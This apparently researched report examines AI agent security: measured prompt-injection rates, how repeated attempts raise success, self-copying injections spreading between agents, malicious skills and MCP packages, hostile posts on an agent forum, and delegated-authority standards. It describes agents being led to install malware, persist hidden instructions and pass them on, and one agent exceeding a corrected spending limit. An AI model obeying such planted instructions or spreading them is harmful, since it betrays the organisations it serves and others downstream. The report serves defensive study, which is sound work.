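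Participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, and they usually had to conceal the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, which gives the 8.5%. An attacker who did not mind discovery would have succeeded about twice as often.

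Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because the participants knew so much, but this holds only for attackers of similar skill. OpenAI rebuilt the contest's scenarios and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1, one of the models in the original contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

More capable models are not reliably safer. In the contest, models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with their vulnerability, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Anthropic's larger models were less vulnerable than its smaller ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, and attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation in vulnerability to how each developer trains its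 models.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) has more recent figures and covers several kinds of attacker. The table gives the model's results without the extra filters that Anthropic's products use to detect injections.

| Task | Attacks used | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 fixed attacks from contests that did not include this model | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 attempts |
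| Graphical interfaces | Automated attacker, optimised on the 14 test scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| Web browsing | Attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
| Coding | Automated attacker, trained on the 40 test scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| Coding, stronger attacker | As above, with longer training on more varied attacks | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |

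The highest rate per attempt is about 800 times the lowest, for the same model in the same month. A buyer who sees only the first row would therefore get a very different impression from one who sees only the last. Anthropic regards the test in the last row as a stress test with an unrealistically well-prepared attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and cannot practise on it.

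Some of the figures also partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system passes it any request that a safety filter flags as possible hacking. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through a response from Opus 4.8, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic's products make the same substitution, so the combined rate is more relevant to customers than the rate for Fable 5.1 alone. The figures are one version old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November.

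Other developers' models did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. After 15 attempts, attacks had succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The comparison is not quite equal, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their general safety filters switched on and reached the others through public services that may not have had any.

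In a direct injection, the attacker types hostile text to the model as a user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's direct attacks. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the average failure rate was 3.77% for Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the related models Terra and Luna. Cross reports that 97.13% of indirect attacks on the newer GPT-6 Sol failed, so 2.87% succeeded. The indirect rate is the relevant one for most organisations, because an outsider can seldom type to a company's internal agent. OpenAI's rates are not comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies used different attacks.

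An attacker can prepare an attack without access to the victim's agent. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on other models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked only on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Someone who finds an attack that works on a well-defended public model therefore has a good chance of using it successfully against a company that runs a different model.

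Nearly all of these tests took place in simulated workplaces. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published about its own model, Gray Swan had repeated the contest through August 2026 and was running a three-week bug bounty against production harnesses, the software that people actually use. The bounty's results should be closer to real conditions.

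### What repetition does to a small rate

An injection that rarely works is more likely to succeed at least once if the attacker repeats it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, this probability is 9.6% after 10 attempts, passes 50% at the 69th, and reaches about 63% after 100.

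For any small success rate p, an attacker who makes 1/p attempts has the same 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who cuts the rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes the attacker send 1,000 messages instead of 100 for the same chance of success. That is a real improvement if each attempt takes an hour of skilled work or risks discovery, but it adds little work for the attacker if the messages are automated emails.

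Real attempts are not independent, and several published results show how far off the formula's predictions are. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat reported figures for two older Anthropic models at different numbers of attempts. The table compares these figures, and some from the 2026 system card, with what the formula predicts from the rate per attempt.

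| Model and test | Source | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interfaces | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Anthropic | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
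| Sonnet 5, coding | Anthropic | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% (7 of 40 scenarios) |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Anthropic | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 77.5% (31 of 40 scenarios) |

The formula overestimates the danger in every row, by a little for a few attempts and by a lot for many. This is mainly because it uses an average success rate, while the actual rate differs between situations. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average rate is 1%, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts under the formula. The actual chance in a randomly chosen situation is about 43%, because more attempts don't help where the attack cannot work. Opus 5's test on graphical interfaces is an extreme case. The attacker succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Five successes spread at random would typically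 have fallen in four scenarios.

This means that some tasks may resist hundreds of attempts while others are much more vulnerable than average, and an organisation may not know which kind it has given its agent. Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts can be better than the first. In the contest, attacks on several models began to succeed faster after participants had apparently discovered an effective method and started reusing it.

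Attack attempts are not independent, and this helps the attacker most clearly when a successful message is reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already broken a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. An untested message might have had a 1% chance of working, but one that has worked before has a chance of 50% or more. The attacker therefore needs the hundred attempts mostly to find a message that works, and can then use it against many victims.

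An attacker can spread repeated attempts across many organisations. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection, which is true when they all arrive at one company. If an attacker sends one email to each of 100 companies with similar agents, each company sees a single odd email, and none can see the pattern unless they compare records.

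## Can a compromise spread from one organisation's agents to another's?

An attacker who wants to reach 100 companies by email normally has to send 100 emails. A hijacked agent can reach some of those companies for the attacker, because their agents already expect messages from it. If malicious instructions in a quote hijacked the hospital's agent, it could copy them into its next message to the carrier, whose agent could pass them on to other customers.

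A compromise can also spread between organisations whose agents never exchange messages. Their agents may install the same tool or add-on skill, run the same software package or read the same public posts, and an attacker who corrupts one of these can reach everyone who uses it. Researchers have shown compromises spreading through messages in laboratory tests, but the best-documented real attacks have used shared tools and skills.

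### Messages that copy themselves

An ordinary injection affects the agent that reads it. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, wrote one that also told the agent to repeat it in its output, so that the next agent would receive it too. They tested it on simulated office applications in which one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and passed its work along a chain of other agents, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

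When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, hostile text without the copying instruction rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying version could reach the last agent, but it succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw every message, because a single agent that failed to copy the text stopped the spread.

Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising them. GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom noticed an attack but often copied its text incorrectly or did nothing, which also stopped the spread.

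Lee and Tiwari then simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. From one compromised agent, the text spread to every agent in a town of 10 by about the fifth round of conversations, and in a town of 50 by about the eleventh. To keep spreading, the text also had to get a falsely high score from the model that rated each memory's importance. Otherwise, the agents stopped recalling it and the infection died out within three rounds. Every agent in these experiments belonged to one simulated system, and both models are now several generations old.

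### Requests from a trusted agent

An attack can spread between agents without the hostile text copying itself if one agent does what another asks. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, would install malware that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Seventeen did so when the instruction came directly from a user, and 15 did when it was in hidden text in a document. All 18 did when one agent read the document and asked a second agent, which could run commands, to carry out the instruction.

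These figures are counts of models, not attempts. Lupinacci and colleagues prepared six hostile prompts and, in the first two tests, counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. The result of 18 out of 18 shows that an attacker could compromise all 18 models through another agent, but not how often a given prompt would succeed.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. The evidence for this is limited, because only three models resisted at least one of the other attacks but complied when the request came from an agent. The second agent's instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations, which may partly explain its compliance. Both agents belonged to the same system. A model might comply less readily with an agent identified as another company's, but the experiment did not test this.

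### Tests on real agent software

In 2026, researchers moved from testing simulated applications to testing software that people use. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. A compromised agent tried to persuade a second agent to add instructions to the file that it reads at the start of every session. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on.

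In 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The compromised agent could make up to three attempts per trial. With DeepSeek V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after all three.

The most effective method combined both routes by having the compromised agent recommend a malicious skill. This succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% when the agent sent the instructions in a message and 51% when it sent a link to a web page. In separate tests of chains limited to five hops, infections that used a skill travelled 4.8 hops on average and those that used direct messages travelled 3.0. Each agent rewrote the message before passing it on, and the instructions gradually became vaguer and less commanding, whereas a skill stays the same however many agents install it.

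This fading may not protect anyone for long. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used language models to search for hostile text that would keep its effect after agents had summarised and paraphrased it. They report a three-hop infection across different agent frameworks, without adapting the text to each one. That is closer to how an attack would spread between companies, which may use different software. They withheld the frameworks' names and most success rates while the developers worked on fixes, so it is unclear how reliably the infection spread.

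An agent can also spread an infection that does it no visible harm. When Zhang and colleagues stopped agents from running the hostile commands, the agents still saved the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%. *AgentWorm* calls these agents "asymptomatic carriers". A company that looked only for damage on its own systems would miss them.

A compromise does not always spread, because an agent can refuse to pass on hostile instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which a person used encoded text, an image and fake signs of authority to try to get an agent to broadcast such instructions to other agents. The agent refused every time, though this was only one agent facing hand-made attacks.

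Harm can spread from agent to agent even when none of them is compromised. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) compares this to lawyers copying a made-up legal citation from one another in good faith. A false glove recall notice could spread through purchasing agents in the same way. Each agent would be right to act on a recall notice, so a search for hijacked agents would find none.

### Malicious tools and skills

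A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that shows an agent how to do a task. OpenClaw users get many of their skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, investigators found a large malicious campaign there and named it ClawHavoc. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), by 5 February they had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills had names similar to popular ones and installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. To publish a skill, a user needed only a single file and an account more than a week old.

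Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites an audit by the company Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour, or 0.16%. The studies covered different collections and used different standards of proof, and a few prolific accounts can greatly change the total. These figures don't measure how many people or companies lost anything.

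Most of these attacks would be familiar to a security engineer. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% included instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. The harmful part was mostly conventional malware. But an agent may now follow the installation instructions itself, without a person questioning why a calendar skill needs an unknown program.

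MCP servers carry the same risk. In 2025, somebody published a server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public directory of software packages. It imitated the official software of Postmark, an email service. The first versions worked properly, according to Koi Security, which discovered the attack. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker, and *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public malware record, confirms this change. A company that inspected an earlier version before installing it would have found nothing wrong, and its agent's emails would still have arrived normally after the update.

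ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports more than 1,643 downloads before the package was removed. This is a count of downloads, not victims, and some were probably of the harmless versions.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a public forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents belong to many owners and read one another's posts, so it offers a rare chance to observe hostile text outside a laboratory. Riegler and Gautam's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) covers 19,802 posts from roughly the first 72 hours. Of these, 506 (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at the agents reading them.

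Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts but did not measure how many agents obeyed, so their conclusion that the techniques were effective goes beyond their data. The attempts varied in seriousness. One account published 60 posts, nearly all identical, that told agents to upvote a post and follow an account. People were behind at least some of the hostile accounts. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that the two most prolific manipulators had been instructed to behave that way.

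*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reported similar results from a larger sample. It used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 17 days and labelled 3,378 of them (1.5%) as explicitly malicious. Some tried to steal credentials, and others urged agents to run commands or install untrusted skills. This study also counted posts that agents might read, without measuring how agents responded.

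In *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, Zenity Labs came closer to measuring success. Its researchers planted posts that linked to a harmless page they controlled. Crude injections had mostly failed in earlier trials, so the researchers wrote posts that resembled interesting technical reports and used several accounts to upvote them. Moltbook agents checked for new posts every 30 minutes by default. In less than a week, the page received visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

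The experiment shows that one group of strangers could get agents on machines with many different owners to open a link. Opening a link is normal for an agent that browses a forum, though, and an agent that opens a harmless page might still refuse to hand over a password. Some accounts also republished versions of the posts, which is the closest these studies come to showing spread between agents in real use. But the accounts' owners may have told them to, because anyone who runs a Moltbook agent can dictate its posts.

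Agents can also use the same forum to warn each other. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes agents that recognised an attempt to steal cryptocurrency and alerted others in the comments. It is unknown whether the attempt ever succeeded.

### When does an infection grow?

Suppose, as in a simple model from epidemiology, that each compromised agent contacts k others and compromises each with probability p. Each one then produces kp new compromised agents on average. The compromise tends to keep spreading if kp is greater than 1 and to die out if it is less.

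With k = 5 and p = 0.30, kp is 1.5. If better defences halve p to 0.15, kp falls to 0.75. The table shows the average result, starting from one compromised agent.

| | p = 0.30 | p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases in round 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| New cases in round 5 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| New cases in round 10 | 57.7 | 0.06 |
| Total after 10 rounds, including the first agent | 171 | 3.8 |

Halving p cuts the total by a factor of about 45 because it brings p below the epidemic threshold, which is 0.20 when k = 5. A defence can therefore prevent an epidemic even if it lets some attacks through. An infection can also die out by chance while only a few agents are infected. Even at p = 0.30, this happens to about 32% of infections that start with one agent.

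Some measured rates are well above the threshold. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents and reported an overall success rate of 31.2% before adding defences. The rates measured in *AgentWorm* would give a kp of 2.0 to 4.2 if each agent contacted five others, a number that Zhang and colleagues guessed rather than measured. On that assumption, they projected that an infection could level off at about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents, even if all ran the most resistant model.

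k also depends on how long an agent stays compromised, because it counts every partner the agent contacts before somebody repairs the agent. An agent that reaches five new partners a day has k = 5 if its owner repairs it after one day and k = 10 after two. At p = 0.15, that extra day raises kp from 0.75 to 1.5. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the hostile instructions were still in place after five restarts in all 90 trials, so restarting an agent would not have repaired it.

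### How real networks differ from the model

In the model, every agent has the same number of contacts. Suppose that 99 agents in every 100 have one contact each and the other has 401. The average is still five, but at p = 0.30 an agent with one contact infects 0.3 others on average, while the well-connected one infects about 120. Most infections would die out quickly and a few would become very large. A marketplace such as ClawHub is like the well-connected agent, because one malicious skill can reach thousands of agents without passing from one to the next. The marketplace's operator can also protect them all by removing the skill.

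Real agents also contact the same partners repeatedly. A hospital's agent may exchange hundreds of messages with ten suppliers, but it can infect each of them only once. The model counts every contact as new, so it overestimates growth in a small, close-knit group.

Public forums may produce fewer chains of infection than their size suggests. *Form Without Function* (2026) analysed 1.3 million Moltbook posts and found that in 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply. Zenity Labs found that new posts stayed visible for only five to ten minutes before others pushed them down, so other agents would have to read an infectious post within that time for it to spread.

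Defences in use may also differ from those in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside their test network, because other messages in real channels may distract an agent from the hostile one and people may notice something odd. However, they found no sandbox switched on in any of the 82 OpenClaw configuration files from public code repositories that they could analyse, although OpenClaw's own sandbox had stopped the infection completely in their tests.

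### Why the same model makes failures coincide

The spread model also treats each agent's chance of infection as independent, which is a poor assumption when many organisations use the same few language models. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of being compromised by a particular message, an average of one will be compromised, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the probability that all ten are compromised is one in ten billion. If all ten companies run the same model in the same way, and the message either always works on that model or never does, the probability is 10%.

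Compromising ten organisations' agents at once does more harm than compromising them at different times. A hospital whose glove supplier has been compromised can usually buy from another, but this doesn't help if the other supplier's agent fell for the same message on the same day.

A shared model also weakens checks between agents. If the hospital asks a second agent to review a payment, and both run on the same model, the text that misled the first may also mislead the second. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement between agents can make the evidence look stronger than it is when the agents share a model, a source or exposure to the same attacker.

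Using different models slows an infection only if the models have different weaknesses. In the *AgentWorm* trials, attacks by direct message succeeded 31% of the time against Kimi K2.5 and 96% against MiniMax-M2.5, so a mixture of models would slow an infection that spread by message. It would do less against malicious skills, which succeeded between 87% and 91% of the time against four of the five models.

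### Has this happened between real organisations?

Attackers have corrupted tools and skills that unconnected people then installed. In both the postmark-mcp package and the ClawHavoc campaign, one attacker reached many owners' systems through a shared source. It is much less clear how many of those owners were companies, because OpenClaw is popular with individuals and the available figures are for packages and downloads, not organisations that lost data.

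The evidence for infection by message is weaker. Zhang and colleagues, and also Zha and Wang, showed that it works on real agent software, but only in isolated tests. On Moltbook, agents with different owners acted on strangers' posts and some accounts repeated those posts, but nobody established that one agent had compromised another. None of these studies documents a self-copying message passing from one company's agent to another's outside a test.

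Part of the explanation may be that, as Reid and colleagues found, companies had rarely connected their agents to one another by mid-2026, so k was close to zero for most of them. Investigators might also miss an infection that crossed between companies, because each company's logs contain only its own part of the chain. For now, a company has more reason to worry about the skills its agent installs than about an infectious message from a supplier. That could change quickly as companies connect their agents, because success rates in the laboratory are already high enough for an infection to grow.

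## How can one organisation know whom another's agent acts for, and what it may do?

Before shipping gloves that an agent has ordered in a hospital's name, a supplier needs to know which agent sent the order, who that agent's principal is, and whether the principal permitted this order. The supplier can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, an impostor's agent may use the hospital's name, or the hospital's own agent may order a scanner when it only has authority to buy gloves.

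### Why a borrowed login is a poor answer

The quickest way to let an agent use another company's website is to give it a person's username and password. If the hospital's agent logs in as the procurement officer, the supplier cannot tell whether the officer or an agent is using the account, or which agent it is. The supplier can guess that the principal is the hospital, but a thief with the password would look the same. The login also carries all of the officer's rights, so the supplier knows that the officer may place orders but cannot tell whether the officer wanted this one.

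In *Back to the Future*, two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write that people now commonly share credentials with agents in this way. Developers often use an API key instead, a long secret string that a program presents in place of a password. A key does not prove who is using it, usually gives broad access, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% give agents their own identities.

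Some agents work by clicking through web pages meant for people. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), this bypasses the controls that companies place on programs, and a website can hardly tell the agent's actions from the user's.

### How a delegated token works

South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, recommends replacing borrowed logins with explicit delegation. Most proposals build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. The application receives an access token, usually a signed record of what it may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed extending OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, so users could delegate authority to agents.

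Suppose the hospital uses OAuth for its glove order. The procurement officer signs in to an authorisation server and approves the agent's request. The server issues a token that names both the officer who delegated the authority and the agent that received it. The supplier can then record that the agent placed the order on the officer's behalf.

The supplier must also trust the server that issued the token. This is easy if the supplier runs the server and the officer has an account there. If the hospital runs it, the supplier must already have a reason to trust its information about the hospital's staff and their spending limits.

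The hospital's agent now asks a logistics company's agent to arrange a delivery slot with the supplier. If the hospital's agent passed on its own token, the logistics agent could also place orders, so the hospital's agent obtains a narrower token to pass on instead.

| | Token for the hospital's agent | Token for the logistics agent |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of | Procurement officer | Procurement officer |
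| Acting agent | Hospital's purchasing agent | Logistics agent, at the purchasing agent's request |
| Permitted actions | Request quotes, order gloves up to $5,000, book delivery | Book delivery for this order |
| Expires after | One hour | Ten minutes |

The hospital's agent can ask the authorisation server for the narrower token. This makes each hand-over take a little longer, but the server keeps control of every token. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder add restrictions without contacting the server. This is faster and suits agents that form teams as they work, but it makes the tokens harder to withdraw.

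When the logistics agent presents its token, the supplier has to verify the whole chain of delegations back to the officer. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that nobody has deployed a standard for verifying longer chains. Verification is harder when the chain crosses organisations, because each may use a different authorisation server.

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but a negotiation may outlast the token. Applications therefore often also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential they exchange for new access tokens. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting a permission only for the task that needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards. It acknowledges that this is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day.

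The hospital may also want to revoke a token before it expires. If the supplier checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will not know that the token has been revoked. An agent that acts every ten seconds could then take up to 360 more actions with a one-hour token. South proposes limiting the number of uses as well as the time, so a token with 20 uses left would allow at most 20 more actions, however late the revocation arrived.

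Revoking a token is hardest when an agent has narrowed its permissions itself and passed it on, because the issuer may not know who holds it. South calls this problem largely unsolved. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets organisations notify one another of security events in near real time, but notices have no effect at companies that have not adopted it.

### A limit that changes during the negotiation

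Reid and colleagues give an example of authority that changes while an agent is using it. A company sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware, with authority to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access-management system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

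The table assumes an agreed price of $16,000.

| Event | Limit in the company's system | Limit the agent uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation starts | $20,000 | $20,000 | Agent may negotiate |
| Company corrects its mistake | $10,000 | $20,000 | Agent does not notice |
| Price agreed, no fresh check | $10,000 | $20,000 | Agent closes the deal |
| Price agreed, fresh check | $10,000 | $10,000 | Agent stops and asks the company |

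The fresh check prevents the deal because it compares the price with the limit in force when the agent commits. It needs a person only when the price is over that limit. This is useful because, as NIST warns, people who receive too many approval requests start to accept them without thinking.

The check is more reliable if it does not depend on the agent. The marketplace could refuse to record a deal until the company's own system had confirmed the amount, so that a hijacked agent could not skip the check. The company's system can close the short gap between the confirmation and the deal by reserving the money when it confirms, as a bank does when it approves a card purchase. Reserving the money also protects a buyer that negotiates with several suppliers at once. Without a reservation, two $8,000 deals could each pass a check against a $10,000 limit, even though together they exceed it.

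Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period before a deal takes effect. This would help a company that noticed its mistake only after the agent had committed, too late for a fresh check to catch it. But the seller would have to hold the stock during that period.

### What stolen tokens opened at Salesloft Drift's customers

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from the cloud systems of one connected chat product and used them to take data from many companies. No agent planned the breach, and the published accounts do not describe anyone tricking the product's chatbot. The breach is relevant to agents because they need the same kind of tokens to work across organisations.

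The product was Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Companies connected it to other systems, especially Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The Record reports that the attacker had access to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025. The attacker later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and stole the tokens there. At the time of CyberScoop's report, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into either system or why it kept the tokens in that environment.

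From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker then exported large volumes of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025), though not all of them necessarily lost data.

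The internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare (2025) was one of the affected companies. It used Salesforce to handle customer support and warned that customers' messages could contain access tokens. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 tokens for its own services. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of these tokens and replaced them all. A token for reading support records had exposed credentials for unrelated systems.

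Customers had authorised Drift to read their Salesforce records, and the stolen tokens were valid proof of that authorisation, so the attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens were evidently bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A token can instead be bound to a cryptographic key, so that a thief needs the key as well as the token. This might have stopped the attacker, unless Drift had kept the keys in the same cloud environment as the tokens.

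The tokens' limited scope contained part of the damage. The attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens gave access only to the accounts that customers had connected to Drift, not to the rest of each company's mail.

On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens. Google revoked the email tokens separately. By 28 August, Larsen and colleagues were advising customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, so each customer had to find and replace credentials on its other connected platforms. Salesloft later reported that it had replaced credentials, shortened sessions on its internal systems and reduced privileges to the minimum each function needed.

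### How authority becomes too broad

OAuth does not stop a company from issuing a token that permits almost everything. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from government cybersecurity agencies warns of compromised agents with excessive permissions. Such an agent could approve payments or change contracts, and its actions would still look legitimate in the audit log.

One remedy is an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request permission for a specific transaction. The hospital's token could then cover an order for 400 boxes of gloves instead of all orders. But somebody still has to know in advance what the task requires. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's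 actions at deployment. An agent needs more access if it is allowed to choose a different supplier, and the officer may not know whether the job will require that.

Authority can also grow as agents pass it along, even under the usual rule that each hand-over may narrow a permission but never widen it. If an agent with a $5,000 spending limit gives three helper agents tokens for $5,000 each, no token is broader than the original, but together the helpers can spend $15,000. To prevent this, the authorisation server has to keep a running total of spending for the whole chain.

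The rule also fails if a helper uses its own authority. Suppose the logistics company has a standing account with the supplier that allows it to change order quantities. The hospital's agent asks the logistics agent to double the order, and the logistics agent does so through that account. The supplier receives a valid request for an increase the hospital never approved, and the logistics agent has become a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy applies here too. The agent should use only the hospital's token for the hospital's requests, and that token allows it to book delivery but not to change the order.

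### One party behind many identities

Anyone who can create identities with little effort can pretend to be many independent parties, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Agents make this easier because one person can run thousands of copies of the same software. Suppose a supplier lets every new customer buy $500 of goods on credit. One fraudster with 200 agent identities could take $100,000 without exceeding the limit for any one customer.

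Some systems for connecting agents have issued identities with almost no checks. The Model Context Protocol adopted dynamic client registration, which lets any program register with a server and receive credentials. South criticises it for creating large numbers of clients with no link to a real developer or organisation. A proposed replacement requires a program to publish its details at a web address. This proves that somebody controls the address, but a fraudster can register many addresses.

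False identities also undermine reputation systems, which record how agents have behaved. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity unless identities persist. Its owner can also create agents that praise one another. Project NANDA, a registry under development at MIT, plans to combine reputation signals from many operators. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could distort these scores because the scores come from agents' reports about one another.

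A supplier can defend itself by limiting each principal instead of each agent. The fraudster's 200 agents would then share one $500 credit limit, while an honest company could still run as many copies as it liked. This works only if somebody checks who the principal is. KYAPay, a protocol for agents that are new to a service, puts verified identity details and payment information in one token. A fraudster could still set up many companies, but each would take time and money to set up.

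Such checks reduce privacy, because a permanent identity lets businesses track a person's agent across services. South suggests cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show it has permission without revealing whose agent it is. A supplier that accepted these proofs would still need a way to tell whether two agents had the same principal.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

NIST began its work with the February 2026 concept paper. Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can use existing standards to identify agents, limit their permissions and link their actions to people. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk given in November. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the status as "Soliciting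 Comments" and describes the project as potential. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

The project's first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues chose to start inside enterprises, where organisations have more control over agents and the systems they use. That is sensible, but the first guide will therefore not cover how a supplier should handle an order from an unknown company's agent.

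The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request for information about agent security. Many respondents wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and access that an organisation can revoke at machine speed. They considered NIST's existing digital identity guidelines the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

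In an October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South similarly found that OAuth works well for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation. It falls short when agents cross organisations, keep working long after the user has left, or delegate to other agents. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards, regulations and guidance documents and judged only one, WIMSE/SPIFFE, production-ready. This pair of related efforts gives running programs short-lived cryptographic identities but does not determine what those programs may do. It also depends on control of the computers involved, which separate companies rarely share.

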